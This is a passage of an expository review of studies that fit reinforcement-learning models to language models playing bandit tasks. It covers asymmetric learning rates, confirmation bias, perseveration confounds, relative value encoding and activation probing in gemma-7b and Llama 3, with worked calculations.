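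To see what such rates imply, take the preprint's values and start with an expectation of 0.25, halfway between the two payouts. A win lifts it to

Q = 0.25 + 0.87 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.4675

Each loss then removes a tenth of what is left. After five losses Q is still 0.276, and the sixth brings it to 0.248, just below the starting point of 0.25. With the published version's rates it takes eight losses, so a difference of 0.02 in α− matters quite a lot. If the rates were equal, a single loss would always be enough, because a win followed by a loss would leave Q at 0.25(1 − α²), which is below 0.25 for any α above zero.

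The same arithmetic gives the long-run expectation. If a machine wins with probability p, its Q stops drifting when the average upward step equals the average downward step. An agent that keeps playing the machine will then, on average, expect it to win at a rate of

pα+ / (pα+ + (1 − p)α−)

With α+ = 0.87 and α− = 0.10, an agent learns to expect a machine that wins 25 per cent of the time to win 74 per cent of the time, and a 75 per cent machine to win 96 per cent. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, list such over-optimism as a consequence of asymmetric learning, which they report across contexts and species. The agent still ranks the machines correctly, so it can learn which one to play. Claude improved over the visits, and the average reward it missed by not choosing the best machine fell from 0.09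 dollars on the first visit to 0.05 on the last, an improvement similar to that seen in people.

Schubert and colleagues also found the asymmetry in seven other language models: Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 and four versions of Llama 2. In Claude 1.2, it persisted with three or four machines per casino and with payouts of 1 and 0 or 0.5 and −0.5. But they had to design the prompt carefully to get performance above chance on all their tasks. They needed the gambling story to state the possible rewards and mention that the probabilities differed, and they left out the letters I, U, X, Y and Z because Claude tended to choose some of them and avoid others.

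The Llama 2 models came in two sizes, each with and without RLHF, which also allowed a rough test of what affects the size of the asymmetry. RLHF raised α+ − α− by about 0.21. Each additional billion parameters lowered it by 0.0043, or about 0.27 between the 7-billion and the 70-billion model. These estimates come from only four models in one family, so they are weak evidence about other systems.

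### Outcomes of the machine not chosen

This result could mean that the agent learns more from good news than from bad, or that it learns more from outcomes that support the choice it has just made. Partial feedback cannot separate these descriptions, because a good outcome on the chosen machine always supports the choice. With complete feedback, the descriptions make different predictions, because a good outcome on the other machine is good news about that machine but counts against the choice.

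Schubert and colleagues took this design from a 2020 study of people by Chambon and colleagues. The two machines gave wins with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 in rich casinos, and 0.4 and 0.1 in poor ones. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. In casinos with complete feedback, the history might record that Claude had played machine H and earned 1 point, and would have lost 1 point on machine E. The fitted model had four learning rates, one for each combination of chosen or unchosen machine and positive or negative prediction error.

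Positive errors again had the higher learning rate for the chosen machine, but negative errors had the higher rate for the unchosen one. In the example above, H did well and E would have done badly, so both outcomes would move Claude's expectations a lot. If both payouts had been reversed, Claude's expectations would have moved much less. People in Chambon's experiment showed the same pattern, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

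Schubert and colleagues then reduced the four rates to two, a confirmatory rate and a disconfirmatory rate, which later studies of how language models encode relative values also estimated. The two-rate model had the best support, with an average posterior probability of 0.93, but this is weaker support than it may seem. Each run had at least 160 free choices with complete feedback, so the BIC penalty alone would have given the simpler model a probability above 0.99 if the two extra rates had not improved the fit at all. The result therefore shows that the extra rates usually improved the fit too little to offset the penalty, but not that the merged rates were equal.

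### When someone else plays

The third task tested whether it matters who makes the choice. In half of the casinos, Claude's 40 free choices were randomly mixed with 40 visits on which, according to the prompt, "someone else" had played a machine. These forced choices covered both machines equally often, and their payouts did not count toward Claude's total. Claude could still learn from them, because a machine's chance of paying out doesn't depend on who plays it.

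Claude used this information, and by the end it was missing less reward in these casinos than in those without the extra visits. For its own choices, the fitted learning rates were again asymmetric, at 0.36 for positive prediction errors and 0.08 for negative ones. For the forced choices, a model with one learning rate fitted better than a model with two. Schubert and colleagues concluded that Claude updated symmetrically when the prompt did not imply that it had made the choice.

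Chambon and colleagues had found the same difference between free and forced choices in people. Their four experiments, described in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, also varied the level of reward and whether participants chose by acting or by holding back. The bias appeared in every variant, but only for free choices.

For Claude, the evidence for symmetric learning from forced choices is fairly weak. The model with a single learning rate for these choices had an average posterior probability of 0.78. If a second rate had not improved the fit at all, the BIC penalty would have made that probability about 0.94, given 240 free choices per run. A second rate therefore improved the fit in at least some runs, and a small asymmetry remains possible.

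### Networks trained only on bandits

Schubert and colleagues also asked why the asymmetry arises and whether it might be a good strategy. They trained small transformer networks only on bandit tasks, using meta-reinforcement learning, which has two loops. In the inner loop, the network plays one task with its weights fixed and receives its last choice, the resulting reward and some information about the current trial. In the outer loop, the training algorithm adjusts the weights after each task to increase total reward, then draws a new task with different win probabilities. The network therefore can't succeed by memorising the probabilities and has to become better at learning from its history of choices and rewards.

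After training, they froze the weights and ran the networks on the three casino tasks. The networks outperformed both Claude and people, and their fitted learning rates had the same pattern. The rate was higher for positive errors on the chosen machine and for negative errors on the unchosen one, and a single rate was enough for forced choices. In theory, this kind of training leads toward the Bayes-optimal strategy, the one that earns the most on average given how the tasks are drawn. Schubert and colleagues therefore suggested that the optimism bias "may not be a bias after all" but a rational response to certain problems.

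The comparison is informative, but it doesn't establish that asymmetric updating is rational. The training tasks drew every win probability from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so it is easy to write down how an ideal learner would update. After s wins in n plays of a machine, its estimate of the win probability is m = (s + 1)/(n + 2). One more outcome x, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, changes the estimate to

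m + (x − m)/(n + 3)

This is the prediction-error rule with a learning rate of 1/(n + 3). The rate shrinks as evidence accumulates, but it doesn't depend on whether the outcome is a win or a loss, or on whether the agent or someone else made the play. An ideal learner would therefore have no asymmetry in its estimates.

If the trained networks came close to the ideal, at least part of their fitted asymmetry must come from describing them with constant learning rates. Suppose a network has played its preferred machine ten times. The next loss should move its estimate by only a thirteenth of the prediction error, so the network will usually stay with that machine. A model with constant rates can fit this behaviour with a small α−, and staying after a win is compatible with a large α+. The networks may instead have fallen short of the ideal and learned a real asymmetry, but the fitted rates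 alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

A more direct way to test whether asymmetry helps is to simulate agents with different learning rates and compare their earnings. Schubert and colleagues cite simulations by Lefebvre and colleagues from 2022, in which an optimistic asymmetry worked best when wins were rare and a pessimistic one when wins were common. The long-run formula shows why. In a poor casino, where the two machines win 10 and 40 per cent of the time, a learner with the rates from the third task (0.36 and 0.08) estimates 33 and 75 per cent. The gap grows from 30 points to 42, which makes the better machine easier to find. In a rich casino, where the machines win 60 and 90 per cent of the time, the same learner estimates 87 and 98 per cent. The gap shrinks to about 10 points, and the better machine is harder to find.

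*Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* cites simulations in which confirmation bias helps most when payout probabilities are stable, because overweighting supportive outcomes protects a correct choice against noise. The advantage shrinks when the probabilities change. Schubert and colleagues used only tasks with stable probabilities, and left open whether language models would still update asymmetrically when doing so reduces their reward.

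### How repetition can look like optimism

The main objection to all these estimates comes from research on people. An agent that tends to repeat its last choice will often stay with a machine after a loss. If the fitted model has no term for this tendency, called perseveration, it can fit those choices only if the loss has little effect on Q.

Consider an agent with a single learning rate of 0.4, β = 10 and expectations that start at 0.25, in a task where a win pays 0.5 and a loss nothing. It also has a bonus of 1 for repeating its last choice. It has just played machine A for the first time:

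| Outcome of A | New Q_A | Effect of learning on the score of A | Repetition bonus | Probability of repeating A | Rate needed without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.35 | +1 | +1 | 0.88 | α+ = 0.8 |
| Loss | 0.15 | −1 | +1 | 0.50 | α− = 0 |

A model without the bonus would reproduce both probabilities exactly with α+ = 0.8 and α− = 0. The agent learns equally from wins and losses, but its fitted rates would closely resemble Claude's. The two explanations make different predictions over a longer run, so a real fit would be a compromise between them.

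Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated agents that had equal learning rates and tended to repeat recent choices. They then fitted a model with separate learning rates but no repetition term, and the fit showed a clear but false asymmetry. With complete feedback, it showed the whole confirmatory pattern, including the reversal for the unchosen option, so the objection still applies to Claude's results on that task. Conversely, when the simulated agents did learn asymmetrically, fitting a model with a repetition term but no separate learning rates produced false evidence of perseveration.

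Their solution was a hybrid model with separate learning rates and a choice trace, which records recent choices much like the choice kernel. They applied it to 143 people with partial feedback and 143 with complete feedback. Adding the trace to the model removed the usual asymmetry in both groups. A bonus for only the most recent choice was not enough to remove it, so the repetition habit seems to have built up over several trials. The hybrid model removed the asymmetry from only one of two older datasets.

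Stefano Palminteri, who had worked on several of the original human studies, responded in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023). The paper reanalysed nine experiments with 363 people, including data from the critics. Adding a choice trace made the confirmation bias significantly smaller, but the bias remained significant in most experiments and in all nine combined. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, treat both processes as detectable in people and compare how useful they are.

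Even the hybrid model can produce a false asymmetry. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran fitted a model with a single learning rate and a choice trace to the participants of ten experiments, simulated new data from it and fitted the hybrid model to those data. The simulated agents had no asymmetry, but the hybrid model's fits showed one in nearly every experiment. One cause was the prior on the strength of perseveration, which pulled the estimate toward zero, so the fits accounted for some of the repetition through unequal learning rates. Short experiments made the problem worse.

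They therefore proposed comparing the asymmetry measured in people with the false asymmetry that such simulations produce. Some published confirmation biases failed this test, but others passed, as did the combined result across studies. The evidence now favours a real asymmetry in people, though a smaller one than the early fits suggested.

### What would settle it for language models

Neither Schubert and colleagues' models nor the CogBench fits included a perseveration term. Schubert and colleagues acknowledged that some other process might explain the pattern, but said that experiments with people had not yet supported the alternatives. They overlooked Sugawara and Katahira's results from three years earlier.

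The forced-choice task does not rule out perseveration, even though the asymmetry disappeared when someone else played. A tendency to repeat one's own choices would distort the learning rates for those choices but not those for forced choices. The result is better evidence against the simpler habit that Binz and Schulz suspected in GPT-3, of copying a phrase that has recently appeared. The machine's letter appears in the prompt whoever played it, so copying should have distorted the forced-choice rates too.

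The most informative trials are those on which a machine has never given a reward. Suppose an agent starts with equal expectations, plays A and loses. As long as α− is above zero, Q_A is now lower than Q_B, whatever the value of α+. An agent guided only by expectations will then switch more often than it stays, but a strong enough habit of repeating choices will make it stay more often. A fit to the whole run mixes these trials with many others, but researchers could count the stays and switches on these trials in the existing data.

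Language models also allow a cleaner experiment than people do, because the experimenter can write the entire history. For example, the history could say that the model has played F three times and J once, and lost every time. With α− = 0.10 and a starting value of 0.25, Q is 0.182 for F and 0.225 for J, so any learner of this type should prefer J, while an agent that repeats its past choices should prefer F. Swapping the letters and the order of the lines would control for any preference for a particular letter or position. Changing "you played" to "someone else played" would then show whether any preference for F depends on the choices being described as the model's own.

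Refitting is also easier than in human research. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that removing the prior reduces the false asymmetry, but eliminating it takes more trials than a person could reasonably do. With a language model, researchers can pool runs and easily add more. Other groups have since fitted perseveration terms to newer language models. For the models tested in 2024, the gap between 0.87 and 0.10 is probably best read as an upper limit on the asymmetry in updating, because any tendency to repeat choices would have widened it.

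## Relative values: how outcomes are encoded, 2024 to 2025

The first studies to fit learning rates to language models relied on the assumption that the models encode each payout at face value, regardless of what the other machine paid. Research on people had already given reasons to doubt this.

### The transfer test in people

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people choose between abstract symbols, which appeared in fixed pairs during the learning phase. In one pair, the better symbol won 1 euro on 75 per cent of plays and the worse one on 25 per cent. A second pair had the same odds but paid only 10 cents, and two more pairs had losses instead of wins. Choices within these pairs can't show whether someone has learned what a symbol is worth or only that it beats its partner, because both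 kinds of knowledge lead to the same choice. After the learning phase, people therefore took a transfer test, in which they chose between the symbols in every possible pairing, most of them new, without feedback.

The better 10-cent symbol earns 7.5 cents per play on average, and the worse euro symbol earns 25 cents. People nevertheless picked the 10-cent symbol on 71 per cent of the transfer trials that included it, and the euro symbol on only 41 per cent. They also preferred the 10-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two.

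Bavard and colleagues explained this with a model in which the subjective value of an outcome combines its absolute amount with its standing in the pair, and ω is the weight on that standing. The average ω was 0.44 in the learning phase and 0.50 in the transfer test. In the learning phase, it was 0.52 for people who saw both outcomes on half of the trials and 0.29 for people who saw only the outcome of their own choice, as expected if ω reflects comparison. People with a higher ω did better on the 10-cent pairs, where the absolute difference is small, and worse in the transfer test. A model that stored absolute values and rescaled them only during choice fitted less well. Its expectations still rank 25 cents above 7.5, so it cannot produce the reversal.

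Hayes and Wedell (2022), in *Reinforcement learning in and out of context*, found that people sometimes preferred one option to another that paid 15 dollars more on average, because the first had been the better option in its original pair. Getting people to think about expected payoffs reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Researchers still dispute the explanation. People often choose a symbol that is better than its partner, and they may keep choosing it out of habit. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, tested this with two pairs whose best options both paid out 70 per cent of the time. One pair appeared 50 times and the other 30. Under relative encoding, people should prefer the option from the rarer pair, because its partner was worse, but 71 per cent of participants chose the option from the more frequent pair.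 A model with absolute values and a repetition bias outperformed the relative-value models in almost all of 15 datasets, including those of Bavard and colleagues.

### The first test on language models

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, January 2024) applied the transfer test to language models. It used a shortened version of Hayes and Wedell's task, with eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The machines in each pair paid averages of 15 and 18 dollars, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, or 33 and 36, with a standard deviation of 1 dollar. Each pair appeared five times, and every line of the history showed the payouts of both machines.

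Hayes and colleagues ran four language models 30 times each. By the fifth visit to a pair of machines, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better one nearly 99 per cent of the time and Llama-2-70B about 82 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 71 per cent and Llama-2-13B only 58, so the researchers left these two out of the rest of the analysis.

The informative transfer choices set the better machine of a poor pair against the worse machine of a richer pair. The table gives the share of choices that went to the higher-paying machine in two of these match-ups, for five versions of the prompt:

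| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, $18 or $21 | GPT-4 Turbo, $18 or $33 | Llama-2-70B, $18 or $21 | Llama-2-70B, $18 or $33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Rate your feelings about each machine | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Estimate the payoff of each machine | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| History states which machine paid more | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| History puts each payout on its own line | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

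With the baseline prompt, GPT-4 Turbo usually preferred the 18-dollar machine to the 21-dollar one, although the prompt listed all the payouts. The bias disappeared in both models when the prompt asked them to estimate each machine's expected payout in dollars before choosing. It grew when each line of the history also stated how many dollars more or less one machine had paid than the other. With this addition, Llama-2-70B chose the 18-dollar machine over the 33-dollar one in 24 of 30 runs. Breaking up the pairs in the history helped GPT-4 Turbo a lot but Llama-2-70B hardly at all.

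These prompts never recorded which machine the language model had chosen, so repeating earlier choices cannot explain the effect here, though it may explain much of the effect in people. Copying a frequently mentioned letter cannot explain it either, because every machine appeared in the history equally often.

Another explanation of the human effect is that people give themselves a small internal reward for picking the better option of a pair. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023), an internal-reward model and a relative-encoding model both captured the transfer choices of 75 people. Hayes and colleagues rule out internal rewards for language models because they assume, without testing it, that these models have no intrinsic goals. Excluding this explanation makes little difference to the fit, because with two machines and complete feedback,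 an internal reward of 1 for the better outcome and 0 for the worse one gives nearly the same equation as relative encoding.

### Five tasks and two prompts

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) reports a much larger study. It was posted as a preprint in May 2024 and published in *Open Mind* a year later. Across 1,200 runs, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral performed five bandit tasks from human research, each followed by a transfer test. The standard prompt listed each round's payouts neutrally, and the comparison prompt also stated how they compared.

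The comparison prompt raised accuracy in the learning phase from 0.746 to 0.815 and lowered it in the transfer test from 0.771 to 0.734. Knowing which machine won each round is enough to choose within the old pairs, but it misleads in new pairings. Most of the gain in the learning phase came from Llama 2 and Mixtral, since GPT-4 was already near the maximum in four of the five tasks. Llama 2 was the exception in the transfer test, where its accuracy rose slightly.

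To measure the bias, Hayes and colleagues gave a machine a higher relative value if it usually paid more than the others in its group. A language model showed the bias if, in the transfer test, it chose the machine with the higher relative value more often than an ideal player who always picks the higher average payout.

| Machines | Payouts | Ideal player | Standard prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
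| 8, in pairs | Wins or losses of 1 euro or 10 cents | 0.625 | 0.643 | 0.776 |
| 4, in pairs | 1 point or nothing | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.787 |
| 8, in pairs | Averages from $15 to $36 in steps of $3 | 0.625 | 0.721 | 0.926 |
| 10, in pairs and threes | Averages from $14 to $86 | 0.969 | 0.811 | 0.936 |
| 8, in pairs | One fixed and one variable payout per pair, $10 to $44 | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.721 |

The comparison prompt produced a significant bias in four of the five tasks. The exception was the task with groups of three, which could not have shown a bias because it had no pairing in which the machine with the higher relative value paid less. The standard prompt produced a significant bias in two tasks, the third and the last in the table.

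In the third task, sixteen pairings set the better machine of one pair against the worse machine of the same or another pair. The machine with the higher relative value pays more in ten of these pairings and less in six, so an ideal chooser would pick it at a rate of 0.625. With the comparison prompt, the language models picked it at a rate of 0.926. Even if they always chose correctly in the first ten pairings, they must have chosen the lower-paying machine about 80 per cent of the time in the other six. The same calculation gives about 26 per cent for the standard prompt. In a version with only two pairs, GPT-4 chose the 21-dollar machine over the 18-dollar one once in 57 valid runs, split about evenly between the two prompts.

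The last task included machines that paid more than their partners in most rounds but less on average. One paid 27 dollars on 80 per cent of plays and 12 dollars on the rest, an average of 24, while its partner always paid 26. Like people, the language models tended to favour machines of this kind.

Hayes and colleagues found the strongest bias in GPT-4 and suggest that the bias may get worse, up to a point, as models become more capable. This is hard to judge from their measure, because random errors in the easy pairings lower the measured rate of bias, so a more accurate language model will tend to look more biased. GPT-4 had the highest transfer accuracy, at 0.847, and its fitted ω was similar to the other models'.

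### The fitted model

The cognitive model has the same three steps as before. Value encoding mixes two rescaled versions of a payout x:

v(x) = (1 − ω) x_abs + ω x_rel

Both x_abs and x_rel use the formula (x − min) / (max − min). For x_abs, the minimum and maximum come from all payouts in the run so far, and for x_rel they come from the current trial only. When there are two machines, x_rel is 1 for the higher payout and 0 for the lower one, however small the difference, so the relative part of v records only which machine paid more.

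The update follows the usual rule, Q ← Q + α(v − Q), where α is α_C for confirmatory outcomes and α_D for disconfirmatory ones, as in the two-rate model of Schubert and colleagues.

Response selection is a softmax with a position bias:

P(choose i) = exp(βQᵢ + bFᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ + bFⱼ)

Here F is 1 for the machine that the prompt names first and 0 for the others.

Hayes and colleagues compared eight versions of this model. Each had ω fixed at 0 or left free, one learning rate or two, and one β for the whole run or separate ones for the learning phase and the transfer test. The fullest version has six parameters. Versions with relative encoding most often had the lowest BIC in every task except the one with points, and adding a second learning rate or a second β usually lowered the BIC too. Fitting the models to 29 runs and predicting the thirtieth gave much the same ranking.

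The average estimates for the full model changed a little between the preprint and the journal version:

| Parameter | Preprint, 2024 | Journal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ω, standard prompt | 0.131 | 0.109 |
| ω, comparison prompt | 0.264 | 0.257 |
| α_C and α_D, standard prompt | 0.483 and 0.166 | 0.488 and 0.155 |
| α_C and α_D, comparison prompt | 0.505 and 0.182 | 0.512 and 0.178 |
| β, learning phase | 20.2 | 17.9 |
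| β, transfer test | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| b | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The accuracy figures are identical in the two versions, so the differences must come from the fitting, and none of them changes a conclusion. The position bias is large. When two expectations are equal, a b of 1.18 gives odds of about 3.2 to 1 in favour of the machine named first. In the transfer test, the bias can offset a shortfall of about 0.10 in Q, where 1 is the whole range of payouts.

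### One trial, step by step

This example uses the lowest pair of machines in the 15-to-36-dollar task and the preprint's estimates for the comparison prompt. The language model chooses the machine that pays 18 dollars, and the other would have paid 15. Payouts so far in the run have ranged from 15 to 36 dollars. This is the model's first visit to the pair, so both expectations are 0.5.

In absolute terms, 18 dollars is 3/21 of the way up the range, or 0.143. In relative terms it is the best outcome of the trial, so x_rel is 1. The subjective value is

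v(18) = 0.736 × 0.143 + 0.264 × 1 = 0.369

The 15 dollars are at the bottom of both scales, so v(15) = 0.

The chosen machine has a prediction error of 0.369 − 0.5 = −0.131. It did worse than expected, which makes the outcome disconfirmatory, and the lower learning rate applies:

Q(18) = 0.5 − 0.182 × 0.131 = 0.476

The other machine has a prediction error of −0.5. A bad outcome for the machine not chosen supports the choice, so the higher rate applies:

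Q(15) = 0.5 − 0.505 × 0.5 = 0.248

Both expectations fall, because 0.5 was too generous for such a poor pair, but the loser's falls about ten times as far. If the transfer test started now, the difference of 0.229 and a β of 11.3 would give

P(choose 18) = 1 / (1 + exp(−11.3 × 0.229)) = 0.93

This leaves out the position bias. With the bias included, the probability is 0.98 if the prompt names the 18-dollar machine first and 0.80 if the prompt names that machine second. The journal's estimates give expectations of 0.476 and 0.244, and again a probability of 0.93.

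### How much unequal learning rates can explain

Relative encoding contributes less to that 0.93 than one might expect. The next table repeats the calculation with ω set to zero, and with a single learning rate of 0.34, midway between the other two:

| | One learning rate | Two learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| ω = 0 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| ω = 0.264 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

A model with two learning rates and no relative encoding already gives 0.89. Over a whole run, it favours the machines it has been choosing, which in the learning phase are usually the better ones of each pair. Hayes and colleagues say this is probably why their model with absolute values, two learning rates and two inverse temperatures reproduced part of the bias.

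In the task with points, unequal rates can reverse a preference by themselves. One pair has win probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the other 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the agent has learned to choose the better machine in each. For the chosen 0.4 machine, wins get the high learning rate and losses the low one, so the long-run expectation is

0.4 × 0.505 / (0.4 × 0.505 + 0.6 × 0.182) = 0.65

For the unchosen 0.6 machine, the rates swap, so the expectation settles at 0.35. An agent with purely absolute values would then prefer a machine that wins 40 per cent of the time to one that wins 60 per cent.

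The points task is also poorly suited to estimating ω. Payouts are 0 or 1, so when the two machines differ, the relative values are 1 and 0, the same as the absolute values. When both machines give the same payout, the range of the trial is zero and x_rel is undefined, so any effect of ω must come from the program's rule for ties. This is the one task where the absolute models won and the estimates of ω were not consistently above zero, but that result is very weak evidence of how the language models encode points.

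The tasks with varied dollar amounts are much more informative. In the 15-to-36-dollar task, each machine pays nearly the same amount every time. After 15 visits, even the lower learning rate has closed about 95 per cent of the gap between the starting expectation and the machine's usual value, so unequal rates hardly matter. With ω = 0, the 21-dollar machine ends up above the 18-dollar one, and reversing that order requires a change to the values themselves.

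The size of ω needed is easy to work out. Being the better machine of a pair adds ω to v, and each extra dollar adds (1 − ω)/21. A machine that is second in its pair therefore has to pay

21ω / (1 − ω)

dollars more to make up for it. With an ω of 0.264 this is 7.5 dollars, so the model predicts a reversal when the gap is 3 dollars but not when it is 9. With the comparison prompt, however, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral strongly preferred the 18-dollar machine to the 33-dollar one. That takes an ω of roughly 0.4, well above the average over the five tasks.

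Model recovery supports the same conclusion. Fitting identified the model that had generated the data 66 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent by chance, and its errors were almost always simpler models with the right kind of encoding. Fitting models to the choices can therefore distinguish absolute from relative values fairly well. The article's main text does not report a similar test for the individual parameters, which would be useful because a somewhat higher ω and a somewhat wider gap between the learning rates can have similar effects.

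The learning rates need a different interpretation here. The prompts in the January test left out the language model's own choices, and the standard prompt in the larger study also lists both payouts neutrally. If that prompt left out the choices too, α_C cannot measure a preference for outcomes that justify the model's decisions, because the model had no record of them. The model may instead give more weight to payouts that favour the machine already ahead, or it may be doing something closer to averaging, which two constant learning rates would describe poorly.

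### Encoding or reading

The evidence for relative values is therefore good, at least in the dollar tasks. It is harder to show that the effect occurs during encoding, where the equations place it, because a language model still has the original payouts in its prompt when it chooses.

The January experiment with estimated payoffs gives a strong hint about where the bias arises. Its prompt contained the same history as the baseline prompt and asked for the estimates afterwards. In the type of transformer behind these models, the internal representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the history had the same representation with either prompt. Yet the bias appeared with the baseline prompt and disappeared when the model was asked for estimates. The absolute amounts must therefore have been available in both cases, but the network used them differently when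 it answered, and in the second case it also had its own written estimates to draw on.

Fitting models to choices cannot distinguish a network that converts each payout to a relative value on arrival from one that makes the same comparisons when it chooses, because both would produce the same choices. Bavard and colleagues could reject rescaling at the choice step for people, but the model they rejected rescaled stored averages rather than going back to a full record and comparing the payouts round by round.

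The history in the comparison prompt contains the words "more" and "less", so a language model could favour the machine that most often comes out ahead in those sentences, without using the amounts. This simpler strategy would produce a high fitted ω and may explain part of the rise from 0.131 to 0.264.

### Relative values in the activations of gemma-7b

Hayes and colleagues also looked inside gemma-7b, a Google model pretrained on text but not trained further as an assistant. They gave it the 15-to-36-dollar task with 40 learning trials. With the standard prompt, it chose the machine with the higher relative value 61 per cent of the time, close to the ideal 62.5, and they describe its learning as weak. With the comparison prompt, it chose that machine 91 per cent of the time. The bias therefore does not require fine-tuning, though in this model it depended on the comparisons in the text.

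They then recorded the activity of all 3,072 units in the final hidden layer at the last token before the answer, for 100 runs of the 28 transfer choices with each prompt. They used linear regression to predict each unit's activity from the differences in absolute value and relative value between the two machines. For the 18-dollar machine against the 27-dollar one, for example, these differences are −0.43 and 1. Because they ran so many tests, they counted a coefficient as significant only if p was below about 0.00000016.

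| Significant coefficient | Standard prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,474 units | 873 units |
| Absolute value only | 481 | 0 |
| Relative value only | 11 | 2,140 |
| Both | 106 | 59 |

The wording of the prompt strongly affected which kind of value the network's units tracked. With the standard wording, 19 per cent of the units tracked absolute value and about 4 per cent tracked relative value. With the comparison wording, 2 per cent tracked absolute value and 72 per cent tracked relative value. The relative values in the fitted model therefore at least correspond to something in the network's activity.

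This is weaker evidence for relative encoding than it appears, because the recordings come from the last token of the final layer, where the network is about to name a machine. Much of the activity there should depend on which machine it will name. With the comparison prompt, it named the machine with the higher relative value 91 per cent of the time, so a unit that carried only the coming choice between the first-named and second-named machine would also correlate with relative value. The regressions did not include the choice. Recordings from earlier layers, at the tokens where the payouts appear, would be a better test of encoding. Other groups have since searched activations for learned quantities more directly.

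### Newer models

Newer systems have replaced all the language models in these experiments, and no published study seems to have repeated the transfer test on their successors. The closest recent evidence comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), in which Marks and Vollberg asked language models to rate how winning or losing between 20 pence and 12 pounds would feel. They fitted a curve to the ratings. An exponent of 1 means that ratings grow in proportion to the money, and an exponent near 0 means that wins of any size get about the same rating.

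When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each outcome in a separate prompt, the exponent was between about 0.16 and 0.20. It rose to between 0.34 and 0.56 when their earlier ratings were in context, and to between 0.87 and 0.98 when they rated all the outcomes in one list. The value a 2026 model assigns to an outcome can therefore still depend heavily on which other outcomes are in its context.

However, seeing other outcomes brought the ratings closer to the actual amounts, whereas comparisons in the bandit history moved choices away from them. The fitted model suggests that this difference arises because a full list shows the whole range of payouts, which x_abs uses, while a line of bandit history shows only the two payouts from one round. Marks and Vollberg found that a choice model based on a language model's own ratings did not reliably outperform one based on money, so the ratings may not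 measure the same thing as the v estimated from choices.

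## Searching the network for the model's quantities, 2024 to 2026

The regressions on gemma-7b found relative values in the model's last layer just before it named a machine. If a language model learns as the fitted equations describe, its activations should also contain an expectation for each option and, after each outcome, a prediction error. Since 2024, several groups have looked for these quantities in open models, whose activations anyone can record and change.

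A positive result can support three different claims. The weakest is that a researcher can decode the quantity from the network's activations. A stronger claim is that the network uses the quantity, so that changing it changes the network's choices. The strongest is that the network computes the quantity by the fitted update rule.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe is a regression that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. It can predict Q even if the network never computed Q. For a fixed α, Q is a weighted sum of past payouts, so if the activations hold the payouts separately, the probe can compute the weighted sum.

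Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned collection. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity. Researchers can then check whether any feature rises and falls with the quantity they are looking for.

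Researchers test whether the network uses a quantity by changing activations while the network runs. They can set a feature to zero, hold it at a fixed value (clamping), or add a chosen direction to the activations (steering). Almost any damage to a network can make its choices worse, so the change should affect choices more than a similar change elsewhere in the network, and ideally shift them in a direction the researchers predicted.

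### Prediction errors over several steps

In a bandit task each choice has its own payout, but in many tasks the payout comes several choices later. The temporal-difference error is the prediction error for such tasks. After an agent takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′, the error is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The update is Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ. With γ = 0, this reduces to the bandit rule, with the raw outcome used as its value.

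Suppose that going left leads to an apple, and going right from there earns 9 points. An agent already expects those 9 points at the apple, but expects only 6 from going left at the start. Going left earns no points itself, but with γ = 0.99 the error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91, and with α = 0.1 the expectation rises from 6 to 6.29. With γ = 0, the error would be −6, and the agent would eventually expect nothing from any first move.

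### Llama 3 70B on a two-step task

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B a task of this kind. The model went left or right to reach an apple or an orange, which gave no points, and then left or right again for points. The same moves always had the same results. In each of 100 runs of 30 episodes, the program made random moves for the first seven episodes so that the history would cover different paths. Llama 3 70B scored far above chance and often found the best path, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

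They compared three models of Llama's choices by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. A learner using the temporal-difference error scored 2,729, one using only immediate reward scored 2,864, and one that repeated frequent past actions scored 5,745. The temporal-difference learner fits clearly better than the immediate-reward learner, but it leaves much of Llama's behaviour unexplained. If the scores are sums over all runs, it gave Llama's actual choices a typical probability of 0.55, or 0.63 if the sums include the random episodes.

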